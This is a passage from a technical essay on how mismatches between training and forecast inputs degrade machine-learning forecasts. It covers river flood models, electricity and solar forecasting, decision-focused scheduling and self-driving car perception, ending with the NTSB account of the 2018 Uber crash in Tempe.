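Their clean-trained model used five variables: temperature, dew point, precipitation, solar radiation and evaporation. Its median NSE in the test years was 0.58 with reanalysis inputs and 0.33 with forecasts of the same variables from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). These medians correspond to squared errors of 42% and 67% of the variance of the flow.

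Konold and colleagues attribute the drop to domain shift, meaning that the forecasts have a different statistical distribution from the training data. But a network they trained on forecasts, as a lower benchmark, scored 0.39, recovering only 0.06 of the 0.25 lost. This suggests that domain shift isn't the whole explanation, because if it were, training on forecasts would have recovered most of the loss.

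Konold and colleagues got somewhat better results by taking a network pre-trained on reanalysis and retraining only its input layers, which convert raw weather into the form that the LSTM uses. This version scored 0.44, compared with 0.41 when they retrained every weight. But the pre-trained network had learned from 31 reanalysis variables, so some of the gain may come from a better model of the basins rather than a better match. With simpler input layers, the method scored only 0.39.

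On these figures, mismatch loss accounts for between a quarter and just under half of the drop. This split is approximate because medians over basins don't add up exactly, and retraining might have recovered more with a longer forecast archive. Still, most of the drop remained after every kind of retraining that used only the five forecast variables.

The experiment was harsher than real use in one respect, because it replaced the whole year of input with one-day forecasts. The network's memory of snow and soil moisture therefore also depended on predicted weather. In real use, a forecaster knows roughly what the weather was over the past year and needs a forecast only for the coming day.

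Switching from the clean data to forecasts changed the source of the weather data as well as its accuracy. The clean data combined temperature from ECMWF's ERA5-Land reanalysis, precipitation from MSWEP and evaporation from a third source. The median basin receives 1,119 mm of precipitation a year according to MSWEP, 1,175 mm according to the forecasts and 1,223 mm according to ERA5-Land. Running the network on ERA5-Land precipitation would therefore have shifted its input by more than the forecasts did, even though ERA5-Land describes past weather. Solar radiation is also about 30 watts per square metre higher in the forecasts than in ERA5-Land.

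A network can learn to subtract a constant offset, so differences of this kind probably account for much of what retraining recovered. Measuring the effect of forecast error alone would also require running the network on a second reanalysis that it had not trained on, which Konold and colleagues did not do.

### Better designs with better inputs

The stronger designs in BiasCast use forecasts only for the final day. An encoder–decoder uses one LSTM to process the past year of reanalysis and a second to process the forecast, with a small network that converts the first LSTM's final state into the second's starting state. A sequential network uses a single LSTM throughout and only switches input layers when the forecast begins.

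| Design | Weather for the past year | Weather for the predicted day | Median NSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained | 5 reanalysis variables | reanalysis | 0.58 |
| Clean-trained | 5 forecast variables | forecast | 0.33 |
| Trained on forecasts only | 5 forecast variables | forecast | 0.39 |
| Input layers retrained on forecasts | 5 forecast variables | forecast | 0.44 |
| Encoder–decoder | 31 reanalysis variables | 5 forecast variables | 0.57 |
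| Sequential | 31 reanalysis variables | 5 forecast variables | 0.63 |
| Clean-trained | 31 reanalysis variables | reanalysis | 0.69 |
| Sequential, with recent river flow | 31 reanalysis variables | 5 forecast variables | 0.71 |

The sequential network received accurate weather for 364 of its 365 days and six times as many variables, so the rise from 0.33 to 0.63 should not be credited to its sequential design. The extra variables alone added 0.11, judging by the two models that ran entirely on reanalysis. The larger of those two scored 0.69, so using a forecast for the last day lowered the sequential network's score by only 0.06. That drop is a better guide to how much one-day forecasts reduce accuracy in practice than the 0.25 drop in the first experiment.

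The comparison between the encoder–decoder and the sequential network is fairer, because both received the same weather. When both used the same type of input layers, the sequential network scored 0.04 higher. It was also more dependable, improving on the forecast-only model in 435 of the 451 basins, compared with 361 for the encoder–decoder. In its worst basin, the encoder–decoder had an NSE of about −158, which alone lowers its average over all basins by 0.35. Konold and colleagues suspect that the translation step between the two LSTMs causes the encoder–decoder's weaker results.

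They also gave the networks old forecasts alongside the reanalysis for the past year, which could have let a network compare the two and work out how the forecasts had been going wrong in each basin. The encoder–decoder's median stayed at 0.57 and the sequential network's fell from 0.63 to 0.62, with some extreme failures.

The better designs improved most on the forecast-only model in dry basins. This was unexpected, because the forecasts differed most from the reanalysis in high, wet mountain basins. Konold and colleagues suggest this is because mountain rivers follow a regular cycle of snowmelt, which the LSTM's memory captures even from poor weather data. Their measure of difference may also help explain the result. It compares the overall distributions of two datasets and ignores dates, so a forecast with the right amounts of rain on the wrong days would show no difference.

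### Recent river flow as a correction

Adding measured flow from the days before the forecast as an input raised the sequential network's median NSE from 0.63 to 0.71 and the encoder–decoder's from 0.57 to 0.66. Flow at a gauge reflects the combined effects of all the rain, snowmelt and evaporation upstream. If the weather data understated last week's rain, the river will be higher than the network would predict from that data alone, and the measured flow reveals the error.

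The score of 0.71 is higher than the 0.69 of the model that ran entirely on reanalysis, but forecast error remains. The reanalysis model received no river flow measurements, which Konold and colleagues accept would improve predictions even with perfect weather data. In terms of the two losses, adding flow measurements as an input reduces the error of the best possible prediction. The measurements don't correct the weather forecast, and they contain no information about rain that has yet to fall.

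The network needs river flow measurements when it runs. Konold and colleagues pre-trained it with river flow and left the flow data out during fine-tuning, hoping the network would retain something useful, but the results got worse. The correction is practical in Austria, where the national service publishes gauge readings within about two hours, but most of the world's rivers have no gauge.

### Pre-training on reanalysis, then fine-tuning on forecasts

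Forecast archives are short, which was already the main difficulty with MOS, but reanalyses are long. One answer is to train on a reanalysis first and then on forecasts. In *AIFL*, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) describe a global river model built this way at ECMWF. They first trained an LSTM on ERA5-Land weather from 1980 to 2019 at 18,588 gauges, then fine-tuned all its weights on ECMWF forecasts from 2016 to 2019 at the 2,010 gauges with suitable records.

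Both stages used the same five weather variables, which avoids one of the confounding factors in BiasCast. The window was 180 days, because a full year brought almost no improvement. During fine-tuning, Taccari and colleagues used one-day forecasts for every day in the window so that the data source would not change suddenly partway through a sequence.

Across the 2,010 basins, the two-stage model had a median KGE of 0.663, compared with 0.645 for a model trained only on forecasts and 0.604 for one trained in a single stage on a random mixture of reanalysis and forecasts. The lead over the forecast-only model is small but probably real, since the two-stage model's median ranged from 0.660 to 0.674 when Taccari and colleagues repeated both stages with three different random starting points. They attribute the lead to the thousands of extra basins in the first stage.

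The poor result for random mixing fits the theory, since a network that can't distinguish between the two sources must learn a compromise that isn't ideal for either. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment did not include a mixed model with source labels.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the pre-trained one is more informative about the mismatch between past and predicted weather. Both received the same forecasts for 2021 to 2024 at 2,003 gauges. In the median basin, fine-tuning lowered Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE) by 0.013 and Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) by 0.032, but average KGE rose from 0.21 to 0.44. KGE rose by more than 0.1 in 17.7% of basins and fell by more than 0.1 in 22.7%.

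These results are compatible because the gains were much larger than the losses. Basins with a marked improvement gained 1.75 on average, which contributes about 0.31 to the overall average, more than the net rise of 0.23. One example is the Hokitika River in New Zealand, where ECMWF forecast too much rain. The pre-trained model's predictions for the river were therefore too high for months, and fine-tuning corrected them.

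For a typical river, the clean-trained model handled one-day forecasts about as well as the fine-tuned one. Mismatch loss was severe only in a minority of basins. This is consistent with the rainfall data, in which the two sources' wet-day distributions differ by 4.5% of average wet-day rainfall in the median basin but by 64% in the worst. Fine-tuning can also do harm, because training on four years of data can overwrite some of what the network learned from forty. The median change of −0.013 is therefore the net effect of reducing the mismatch and losing some of that earlier learning. An operator could keep whichever version works better at each gauge, and Taccari and colleagues mention selective fine-tuning as future work.

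An earlier two-stage model had even less to gain from fine-tuning. *Operational low-flow forecasting using LSTMs* (2024) describes a network that predicts the Rhine's flow up to 46 days ahead at Lobith, where the river enters the Netherlands. Its developers trained it on ERA5 reanalysis, then fine-tuned it on seasonal forecasts that they had already adjusted to match the statistics of ERA5. Fine-tuning improved low-flow predictions only marginally, and only at short lead times. The adjustment may have already removed most of the mismatch between the forecasts and ERA5, but the small archive for fine-tuning could also explain the result.

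### What happens at longer lead times

Taccari and colleagues also ran the fine-tuned model on forecasts issued one to ten days ahead, without changing its weights. Median KGE fell from 0.663 at one day to 0.215 at ten. Beyond five days the median NSE was negative, so in most basins the average flow would have been the better prediction.

Almost all of the fall in KGE came from lower correlation. The average flow and its variability hardly changed, so the model still produced floods of about the right size and number, but at the wrong times. Long-range weather forecasts misplace storms in the same way. Correcting for bias would achieve little because the bias isn't growing.

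The steady variability is a sign of mismatch loss. If the average and the variability are right, KGE equals the correlation r, and NSE equals 2r − 1. With r at about 0.2, as the ten-day KGE implies, NSE would be about −0.6, which is worse than always predicting the average. Multiplying each prediction's distance from the average by r would raise NSE to r², or about 0.05, which is slightly better than always predicting the average.

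At one day the median correlation is 0.81, and by the same arithmetic, shrinking would reduce the squared error by only 4% of the variance of the flow. At ten days, it would reduce the error by about 60% of the variance. About half of the rise in squared error between one and ten days is therefore mismatch loss that shrinking would remove. These figures are only a guide, because they treat a median basin as if it were a real one and ignore the small remaining errors in volume and variability.

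Retraining on ten-day forecasts could raise the correlation as well as shrink the output, because the network might learn to rely less on predicted rain and more on the water already in the basin. Nobody has tested this with AIFL. Its fine-tuning used only one-day forecasts, and Taccari and colleagues leave training for each lead time to later work. The ten-day test may also overstate the loss in real use, because its entire 180-day window probably came from ten-day forecasts, while in daily operation only the last few days would come from them.

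When Storm Henk flooded parts of Belgium in January 2024, AIFL signalled a flood on a small river at Straimont six days ahead. One day ahead, it forecast a peak of 55.5 cubic metres a second, and the observed peak was 56.5. But no training could have prevented AIFL from missing the flood in its forecast of 27 December, because the weather forecast issued that day had little rain at first and then a delayed peak.

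Shrinking also weakens flood warnings. Even with one-day forecasts, AIFL caught only 39% of the days on which rivers exceeded the level they reach about once in 1.5 years, 14% for the five-year level and none for the ten-year level, although its predictions only had to exceed thresholds based on the model's own, lower peaks. Taccari and colleagues attribute the misses to training on squared error, which discourages extreme predictions. Matched training on ten-day forecasts would flatten the peaks further, for the same reason that a long-range MOS equation almost never predicts a gale.

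### Google's global model

Google's system, the best known of this kind, publishes river forecasts up to seven days ahead for more than 80 countries. *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2024) describes its first version, an encoder–decoder trained on data from 5,680 gauges. One LSTM processes the past 365 days of weather, and another processes the seven days of weather forecasts. Each LSTM has its own weights, so the network can rely less on forecast rain than on measured rain.

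Nearing and colleagues tested the model on gauges and years it had not trained on. For floods of a size that occurs once every one, two or five years, its five-day-ahead warnings were at least as reliable as the same-day warnings of GloFAS, Europe's global flood system. Reliability here is the F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of floods the system predicted.

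*Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this design, the memory passed from one LSTM to the other sometimes falls outside the forecasting LSTM's normal range. The predicted flow then jumps at the start of the forecast, and the network spends the first few days stabilizing instead of responding to the weather. BiasCast's problems with its encoder–decoder, in a separate set of basins, suggest the same weakness.

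Google's second version therefore runs two LSTMs side by side over the whole sequence, with no handover. One processes past weather, and the other combines its output with the forecasts to predict the flow. Each weather product has its own input layer, and the network averages the outputs of these layers, skipping any product that is missing. The model can therefore still run when satellite rainfall or a forecast arrives late. During training, the developers randomly dropped a tenth of the inputs so that the network would cope with gaps.

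The second version also takes in forecasts from GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. Cohen and colleagues ran the system with and without it, at gauges whose records were in the training data and at gauges held out entirely:

| Version 2 | Same day, gauges in training | Seven days, gauges in training | Seven days, gauges held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without GraphCast | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
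| With GraphCast | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The figures are median NSE. At held-out gauges seven days ahead, the first version also scored 0.37, so a new network and many more training gauges made no difference there, while a better weather forecast added 0.11. This seems to be the clearest case in river forecasting of better input reducing information loss at long range. The decline from 0.78 to 0.50 over seven days is also much gentler than AIFL's. Google's model uses same-day forecasts along with satellite and gauge rainfall for past days, and uses longer-range forecasts only for the days ahead. This probably explains part of the difference, though the basins and inputs also differ.

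GraphCast's weather forecasts become smoother at longer lead times. Using them as input improved the correlation between predicted and observed river flow but reduced the variability of the predicted flow. A flood model may therefore predict peaks that are too low, but Cohen and colleagues did not score individual floods.

Their main result is that, at gauges in the training data, the new system forecasts six days ahead as well as the old one did for the same day. At held-out gauges, it matches the old same-day forecasts one day ahead. Google Research's *The next chapter in flood resilience* repeats both figures in announcing the release of the code. Both figures come from a statistical test that found no significant drop below the old same-day score, which is weaker evidence than showing that the scores are equal.

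Comments in the open review of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (2026) raise further doubts. The training set grew from 5,680 to 15,923 gauges when the network changed, and no experiment separates the two effects. The referee Dai Yamazaki asks whether some test gauges were new to the training data. If so, part of the improvement would come from local records rather than a better model.

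Another referee, Wenzhong Li, questions how Google fills gaps in the forecast archives. The training data begin in 1980, but ECMWF's forecasts begin only around 2012 and GraphCast's around 2016. For earlier years the developers substitute ERA5-Land because they consider it closely related to both. Konold and his colleague Karsten Schulz add that BiasCast found systematic differences between ERA5-Land and ECMWF's forecasts, and that the forecasts themselves changed with each upgrade. So for most of the training years, the network learns how much to rely on forecasts from data that are actually reconstructions of past weather. The version of AIFL that randomly mixed the same two sources was its weakest, so the effect of the substitution is worth testing. Li suggests running the model on each source for the years that have both and comparing the scores.

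Konold and Schulz also ask why Google's model doesn't use recent river flow measurements as input. Nearing and colleagues left them out because most rivers have no live measurements, and because GloFAS did not use them either. But the six-day gain applies to rivers with gauges, many of which report within hours.

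## Electricity: predicting demand and supply from forecast weather, then scheduling on the result

Power grids store little energy, so operators must decide in advance which power stations to run. A weather model first forecasts temperature, wind and sunshine, and other models, many of them learned, convert the forecast into expected demand and wind and solar output. A scheduling program then determines which power stations to start, how much reserve to hold and when to charge batteries.

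*Load forecasting in pre-dispatch and STPASA*, published by Australia's electricity market operator, AEMO, describes how AEMO forecasts demand. Every half-hour, the system uses past and current demand, along with temperature and humidity forecasts, to produce three demand forecasts, which actual demand should exceed 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. AEMO uses them to plan the coming day and to check whether supply will be adequate up to a week ahead.

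An error can grow between the wind forecast and the power forecast. Below its maximum output, a wind turbine's power rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed, so a wind forecast that is 10% too high gives a power forecast that is 33% too high. Even a calibrated wind forecast can produce a biased power forecast. If the actual wind scatters around the forecast with a standard deviation of 10%, average power is about 3% higher than the power at the forecast speed, the same effect as in the earlier example of y = x².

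### Tests with actual weather and with forecasts

Researchers test these models either ex post, using the weather that occurred, or ex ante, using the forecast available at the time. Li (2022), in *Short Term Ex-ante Load Forecasting*, explains that researchers often choose ex-post tests because they have no archive of old forecasts.

Tests with actual weather and tests with forecast weather are both still common. The main tests in *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026), a study of district heating in two German cities, use actual temperatures. *A Model-Agnostic Correction Framework for Short-Term Building Load Forecasting* (2026) uses archived weather forecasts for its two sets of real buildings and actual weather only for a simulated set.

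An ex-post test, which uses actual weather instead of forecasts, overstates accuracy by an amount that depends on what the model predicts. For Italian gas demand, the typical error was 11% higher with forecast temperatures than with true ones. In *Two-Stage Photovoltaic Forecasting*, Danner and de Meer (2026) measured the effect at two small solar installations, one in Colorado and one in Nevada. For each site, they trained 200 small neural networks on satellite measurements of past weather and tested the networks' average prediction on data from 2022. When weather forecasts replaced the satellite measurements, the mean absolute error rose by 11% at one site and 68% at the other.

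The networks had learned only from measured weather, so both increases combine information loss with mismatch loss. Solar output is also hard to predict for a single roof, because a cloud forecast in the wrong place can change the roof's whole output, while such errors partly cancel across a region.

Demand is easier to predict than supply because yesterday's demand is a good guide to today's. In *On the Influence of Weather Forecast Errors in Short-Term Load Forecasting Models*, Fay and Ringwood (2010) estimated that weather forecast errors made demand forecasts in Ireland about 1% worse. They also cite earlier estimates for other systems that attributed between 17% and 60% of demand forecast errors to the weather forecast.

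An ex-post test can also pick the wrong model. A network that used temperature was among the best of Fay and Ringwood's individual models when tested with actual weather, but it did worse than a network that used only past demand when tested with simulated forecasts. Li measured how much this kind of mistake increases forecast error, using six years of data and real temperature forecasts from a medium-sized US utility. Selecting models by their accuracy with forecast temperatures, instead of actual ones, reduced the error in later years by 2.4% on average, and by 3.1% in the hours when demand was most sensitive to temperature.

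### Why simulated forecast errors need to persist

Researchers without an archive of past forecasts often simulate them by adding independent random noise to each hour's actual weather. Real forecast errors last longer, as when a weather front arrives late and the forecast is wrong in the same direction for hours.

The persistence of errors matters most for daily totals and averages. If hourly errors have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent, they largely cancel, and the error in a 24-hour average has a standard deviation of 0.2. If each hour's error correlates at 0.9 with the previous hour's, that standard deviation rises to 0.7. A test with independent noise can therefore make a daily schedule look much safer than it is.

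Chen, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting*, tested power forecasts for simulated solar plants in five US climate zones by corrupting the input weather forecasts with persistent errors that, like real ones, grow under cloud. At medium and high error levels, neural networks that process the whole sequence of hours were more robust than LightGBM, a decision-tree method fitted separately for each hour ahead. In individual cases, the networks' predictions depended less on the corrupted forecasts and more on past measurements and the position of the sun.

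### Training on measured weather and on forecasts

Fay and Ringwood had many years of weather readings from Dublin airport but few archived forecasts, so they built artificial forecasts for 1986 to 2000 by adding realistic errors to the readings. Because Irish weather arrives in fronts, they divided the record at its turning points and gave the errors in each stretch their own average and spread. The artificial forecasts for the old years were also as accurate as current forecasts, which real archived ones would not have been.

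Fay and Ringwood split the training into two steps. They first trained four small neural networks on actual weather and past demand. One used temperature, another used wind and cloud, a third used only past demand, and the fourth used everything. They then ran the networks on artificial weather forecasts to calculate weights for averaging the four predictions. The weights were based on the sizes of the networks' errors and how those errors varied together.

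The combined prediction had an average error of 2.15% of demand, compared with 2.27% for the best single network, which used only past demand. Calculating the weights with actual weather instead made the combined prediction significantly worse on the same artificial forecasts.

A simplified case with two models shows why. Suppose a weather-based model has an error variance of 4 with actual weather and 8 with forecasts, a history-based model has 6 in both cases, and their errors are independent. The best weight for each model is proportional to the inverse of its variance, so the weather-based model gets 60% of the weight with actual weather but only 43% with forecasts.

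| Weights calculated with | Weather used in the test | Error variance of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| actual weather | actual | 2.40 |
| actual weather | forecast | 3.84 |
| forecast weather | forecast | 3.43 |

Matching only the weights recovers 0.41 of the 1.44 lost. Retraining the networks might recover more but, like MOS, would need a much longer archive of forecasts than the combiner, which needs only enough to estimate a few variances and covariances.

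Li also reviews a 2020 study by Wang and colleagues that trained two kinds of model entirely on simulated forecasts. Both predicted a building's demand from such forecasts more accurately than versions trained on actual weather. But the simulated errors were independent noise, so the gain could differ with real forecasts.

The district heating study used TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2, pre-trained models that can predict a new series from examples in their input without retraining. For a test on 208 days with archived temperature forecasts, the models received both the measured temperatures of the previous 12 weeks and the forecasts issued for those weeks, so they could compare the two and adjust for the forecasts' usual errors. This gave the lowest errors of the arrangements tested with forecast weather. The same idea did not help the river networks in BiasCast.

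### Adding noise to electricity price forecasts

Pütz, Glavas and colleagues (2026), in *SLiDE*, tested how much accuracy models keep when trained on noisy future inputs. SLiDE is a neural network that keeps an internal summary of the past and updates it at every step by applying the same linear rule and adding the effect of that step's future input. The tests covered electricity prices in five markets and a simulated vibrating system. The researchers added random noise to each future input, with a standard deviation half that of the input itself, left past inputs unchanged, and retrained every model.

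All the models were trained on inputs with the same kind of errors they met in use, so their losses should come mostly from the information those errors removed. In the linear case, a model that wasn't retrained on such inputs would lose only a quarter more.

The table compares the mean absolute errors with and without added noise. The price column averages the percentage increases in the five markets.

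| Model | Increase in price error | Simulated system, no added noise | Simulated system, noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MamKO | 8.3% | 0.464 | 0.508 |
| TSMixer | 5.2% | 0.092 | 0.286 |
| Koopman-Subnet | 5.0% | 0.064 | 0.250 |
| CT-Subnet | 4.4% | 0.070 | 0.262 |
| SLiDE | 3.9% | 0.085 | 0.243 |
| TimeXer | 2.6% | 0.160 | 0.284 |
| GCGNet | 2.2% | 0.220 | 0.335 |
| TiDE | 1.2% | 0.143 | 0.281 |

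On prices, MamKO lost the most accuracy, with its error rising 15% in Germany alone. On the simulated system, Koopman-Subnet and CT-Subnet had been the two most accurate models, but they lost the most in relative terms. Their errors nearly quadrupled, and SLiDE overtook both.

A large relative loss on the simulated system doesn't necessarily mean that a model handles noise badly. The errors of the six best models ranged from 0.064 to 0.160 without noise and from 0.243 to 0.286 with it. Most of the error with noise probably comes from the missing information, which limits all six about equally. MamKO's error hardly rose, but only because it was already large without noise.

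Training with noise improved some models in a harder version of the simulation, where a different kind of force drove the system in testing than in training. Koopman-Subnet's error fell from 0.721 to 0.463, even though its test inputs were noisier. Training with noise may have kept it from fitting details specific to the training force.

TimeXer's price errors rose less than SLiDE's or TSMixer's when the inputs were noisy. But when Pütz and colleagues deleted future and past inputs at random in two of the markets, TimeXer's forecasts worsened the most of the three.

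The price benchmarks already contained forecast error before anyone added noise, because their future inputs are the previous day's forecasts of demand and, in some markets, of wind and solar generation. The models were therefore trained on inputs with the same kind of error as their original test inputs, and the experiment measures the effect of additional error.

When predicting day-ahead prices, a forecast may even be a better input than the true value, in which case the information loss would be negative. The day-ahead market sets prices before anyone knows the next day's demand, so bidders rely on forecasts. If everyone expects a windy day, the price falls, even if the wind never comes.

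### What a weather forecast is worth to solar power

Withholding the weather forecast entirely gives an estimate of its value. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this with 479 solar stations in Ningbo, China, in *Foundation-Style Pretraining for Scalable and Transferable Distributed PV Forecasting*. They trained on 340 stations and tested on the other 139. The forecasts they used would have been available at the time.

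They compared several ways of training the same network. One version always received complete weather forecasts. Another, which they call mixed reconstruction, was also trained to fill in randomly hidden parts of its inputs. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the mixed reconstruction version as a percentage of each station's capacity.

| Period predicted | With forecast | 30% of forecast hidden | No forecast | Squared error removed by the forecast |
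|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 12.9 | 13.1 | 16.9 | 42% |
| 1 day | 13.5 | 13.7 | 18.6 | 47% |
| 3 days | 14.7 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 51% |
| 7 days | 16.8 | 17.0 | 21.9 | 41% |

The forecast helps most over three days. Over six hours, recent output already indicates much of what will happen, and over seven days the weather forecast is less accurate. These percentages probably overstate the forecast's value somewhat, because the network was trained with partly hidden forecasts but never with the whole forecast hidden. A network trained without forecasts might use the other inputs better.

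Training on forecasts with gaps also reduced mismatch loss. When 30% of the forecast was hidden, the one-day error of the network trained only on complete forecasts rose from 14.5% to 15.7% of capacity, while that of the mixed version rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%. Most of the first network's loss was therefore avoidable. In this case, the mixed version was also more accurate with complete forecasts.

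### Planning as if the forecast were exact

A scheduler that receives a single number for tomorrow's demand can plan as if it were exact. Treating the best estimate as exact in this way is called certainty equivalence, and in some problems it is the best possible method.

Suppose that demand d has mean μ and variance σ², and that the cost of scheduling q units is the squared difference between the two. The expected cost is:

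E[(d − q)²] = (μ − q)² + σ²

The choice of q doesn't affect σ², so the best schedule is μ, however uncertain the forecast is. The same holds over many steps if the system is linear, its dynamics are known, the costs are quadratic, and the random disturbances are additive and don't depend on the actions. Uncertainty then raises the expected cost without changing the best plan.

Certainty equivalence requires known dynamics because uncertainty about an action's effect grows with the action. Suppose an operator wants to reduce demand by 10 units and can pay customers to use less. Each unit of payment reduces demand by the same uncertain amount, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the operator pays u units, the expected squared miss is (10 − u)² + 0.25u². Treating the average response as certain leads the operator to pay 10 units, which gives 25, while paying 8 gives the minimum,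 20. Errors in a learned model can also do more damage when a planner searches for actions that exploit them.

Electricity scheduling also departs from these conditions because underestimating demand costs more than overestimating it. After an underestimate, the operator may need expensive emergency generation or have to cut customers off, while an overestimate wastes some fuel and reserve capacity.

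### A schedule with unequal costs

Suppose the demand forecast is 100 units and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. Each unit of shortage costs 9 and each unit of surplus costs 1. Adding one more unit to the schedule saves 9 if demand exceeds the schedule and costs 1 if it doesn't. Adding units therefore lowers the expected cost until the probability that demand exceeds the schedule falls to 10%, which happens at 112.8 units.

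| Units scheduled | Average shortage | Average surplus | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100.0 | 3.99 | 3.99 | 39.9 |
| 106.4 | 1.58 | 7.99 | 22.2 |
| 112.8 | 0.47 | 13.29 | 17.5 |
| 120.0 | 0.08 | 20.08 | 20.8 |

With the same forecast, scheduling 112.8 instead of 100 cuts the average cost by more than half. Scheduling exactly what the forecast predicts would save as much only if the standard deviation of the forecast error fell from 10 to 4.4. The remaining average cost of 17.5 comes from uncertainty about demand, and no schedule based on this forecast can avoid it.

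The best schedule depends on the spread of the forecast errors, so a test that uses actual weather (an ex-post test) can lead to a bad one. If the test gives a standard deviation of 5 when the true figure is 10, the operator will schedule 106.4 units and pay 22.2 on average. The demand forecast is no worse, but the operator schedules too little extra supply to cover its errors.

AEMO's three forecasts provide some of this information. One is the level that demand should exceed only 10% of the time, which is the right schedule for the costs in this example. If a shortage instead cost 99 times as much as a surplus, the best schedule would be the level that demand should exceed only 1% of the time.

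### Training the forecaster on the cost of the schedule

Decision-focused learning trains the forecaster on the cost of the decisions that follow from its forecasts, instead of on forecast error. In each training step, the forecaster produces a prediction p, the scheduler uses it to choose a schedule q, and the actual demand determines the cost C. The training program then adjusts each of the forecaster's parameters θ according to its effect on the cost:

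dC/dθ = dC/dq · dq/dp · dp/dθ

The middle factor measures how the schedule responds to a small change in the prediction. It is hard to calculate for power stations because a small change usually leaves the same stations switched on, which makes the factor zero until the schedule jumps. Developers therefore often train with a smoothed version of the scheduling problem.

In the example above, the method simplifies to changing the penalties in the training objective. With a penalty of 9 for each unit of underprediction and 1 for each unit of overprediction, the forecaster learns to predict 112.8 instead of 100. The scheduler can use this prediction directly, but it is 12.8 units too high for a user who wants the average demand.

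Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, tested the approach on generator scheduling, with shortages costing 100 times as much per unit as surpluses. Schedules cost 38.6% less when the forecasting model was trained on their cost rather than on squared error, although its forecasts had larger squared errors. They cost only 8.6% less than with a simpler method that trained on squared error but gave more weight to costly mistakes, so most of the gain was available without passing the training signal through the scheduler.

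Chen, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned their solar model on the scoring rules of three Chinese regions. For one-day forecasts, the average score rose by 8.67 percentage points under the Nanfang rule, which measures errors relative to actual output, but by only 0.29 under the Shandong rule, which is based on ordinary root-mean-square error. The small gain in Shandong makes sense, since the model had already trained on squared error. However, the scores have different scales, so the gains are hard to compare. The experiment also involved no schedules, so it doesn't show whether better scores would make a grid cheaper to run.

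The traditional two-step method first fits the distribution of outcomes and then calculates the best decision. *Estimate-Then-Optimize Versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam, Zhang and Zhao, 2023) proves that this method does better than decision-focused learning when data are plentiful and the forecasting model can represent the true distribution.

In the scheduling example, an operator who knows that the errors are normal can estimate their mean and standard deviation from all past errors, then calculate the 10% level. An operator who instead chooses the schedule that would have cost least in the past relies mainly on the few days when demand was highest relative to the forecast, and needs about 60% more data to estimate the best schedule as precisely.

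The advantage disappears if the assumed distribution is wrong. Danner and de Meer found that the errors of their solar forecasts fitted Student's t distribution, in which extreme errors are more likely than in a normal distribution. With such errors, a schedule calculated from a normal distribution stays wrong however much data the operator collects, while the direct method still approaches the lowest-cost schedule.

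## Self-driving cars: from detection errors to wrong predictions and plans

A self-driving car has to produce its own inputs, whereas a grid operator receives its weather forecasts from outside. The car does this several times a second, using cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Most systems work in four stages. A detector finds objects in the sensor data and gives each one a position, a size and a class, such as vehicle or pedestrian. A tracker links detections of the same object over time into a history. A motion predictor uses that history, often with a map, to forecast where the object will be over the next few seconds. A planner then chooses a path that avoids the predicted positions.

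Each stage passes its errors to the next. The detector slightly misplaces objects, misses some, reports others that don't exist and confuses classes. The tracker can swap the identities of two objects that pass close together. A wrong class causes prediction errors, because a bicycle in a traffic lane will probably follow the lane while a pedestrian will probably cross it. The planner can't avoid a car that the detector missed, and it may brake for one that isn't there.

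### How position errors become speed errors

Suppose a detector locates a car ten times a second, with independent errors of 0.2 metres (one standard deviation). If the tracker estimates speed from the last two positions, the error in speed is the difference between the two position errors divided by a tenth of a second. That is typically √2 × 0.2/0.1, or 2.8 metres per second, so a parked car can seem to move at a jogging pace. Fitting a straight line to a full second of positions reduces the error to 0.19 metres per second. When the tracker's speed is used to predict the car's position five seconds ahead, the prediction is off by about 14 metres with the first estimate and about 1 metre with the second.

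A predictor therefore needs an object's history. A swapped identity does more damage than ordinary position noise. If a track jumps to a neighbour 4 metres away for a single frame, the object appears to move at 40 metres per second.

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found false speeds of this kind in a published detector. The detector had been trained on images half a second apart, but they ran it on images a tenth of a second apart. It then estimated a median speed of 0.41 metres per second for parked vehicles, because it divided small position errors by a shorter interval. Updating its memory every half-second, as in training, removed the false speed, so the developers could fix this mismatch loss without retraining.

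### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had done. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the class and path that the system assigned to her at each moment:

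| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
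| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal assigned to its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, that goal was normally to follow the lane. An unknown object had no goal, and the system treated it as stationary. Whenever the system reclassified an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions and started a new prediction.

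The table shows that when the class stayed the same for long enough, the system had a little history again and predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along the next lane. When the class changed, the system went back to treating the object as stationary. The sensors followed the woman until the crash, but the system never used her movement across the road to predict that she would keep crossing.

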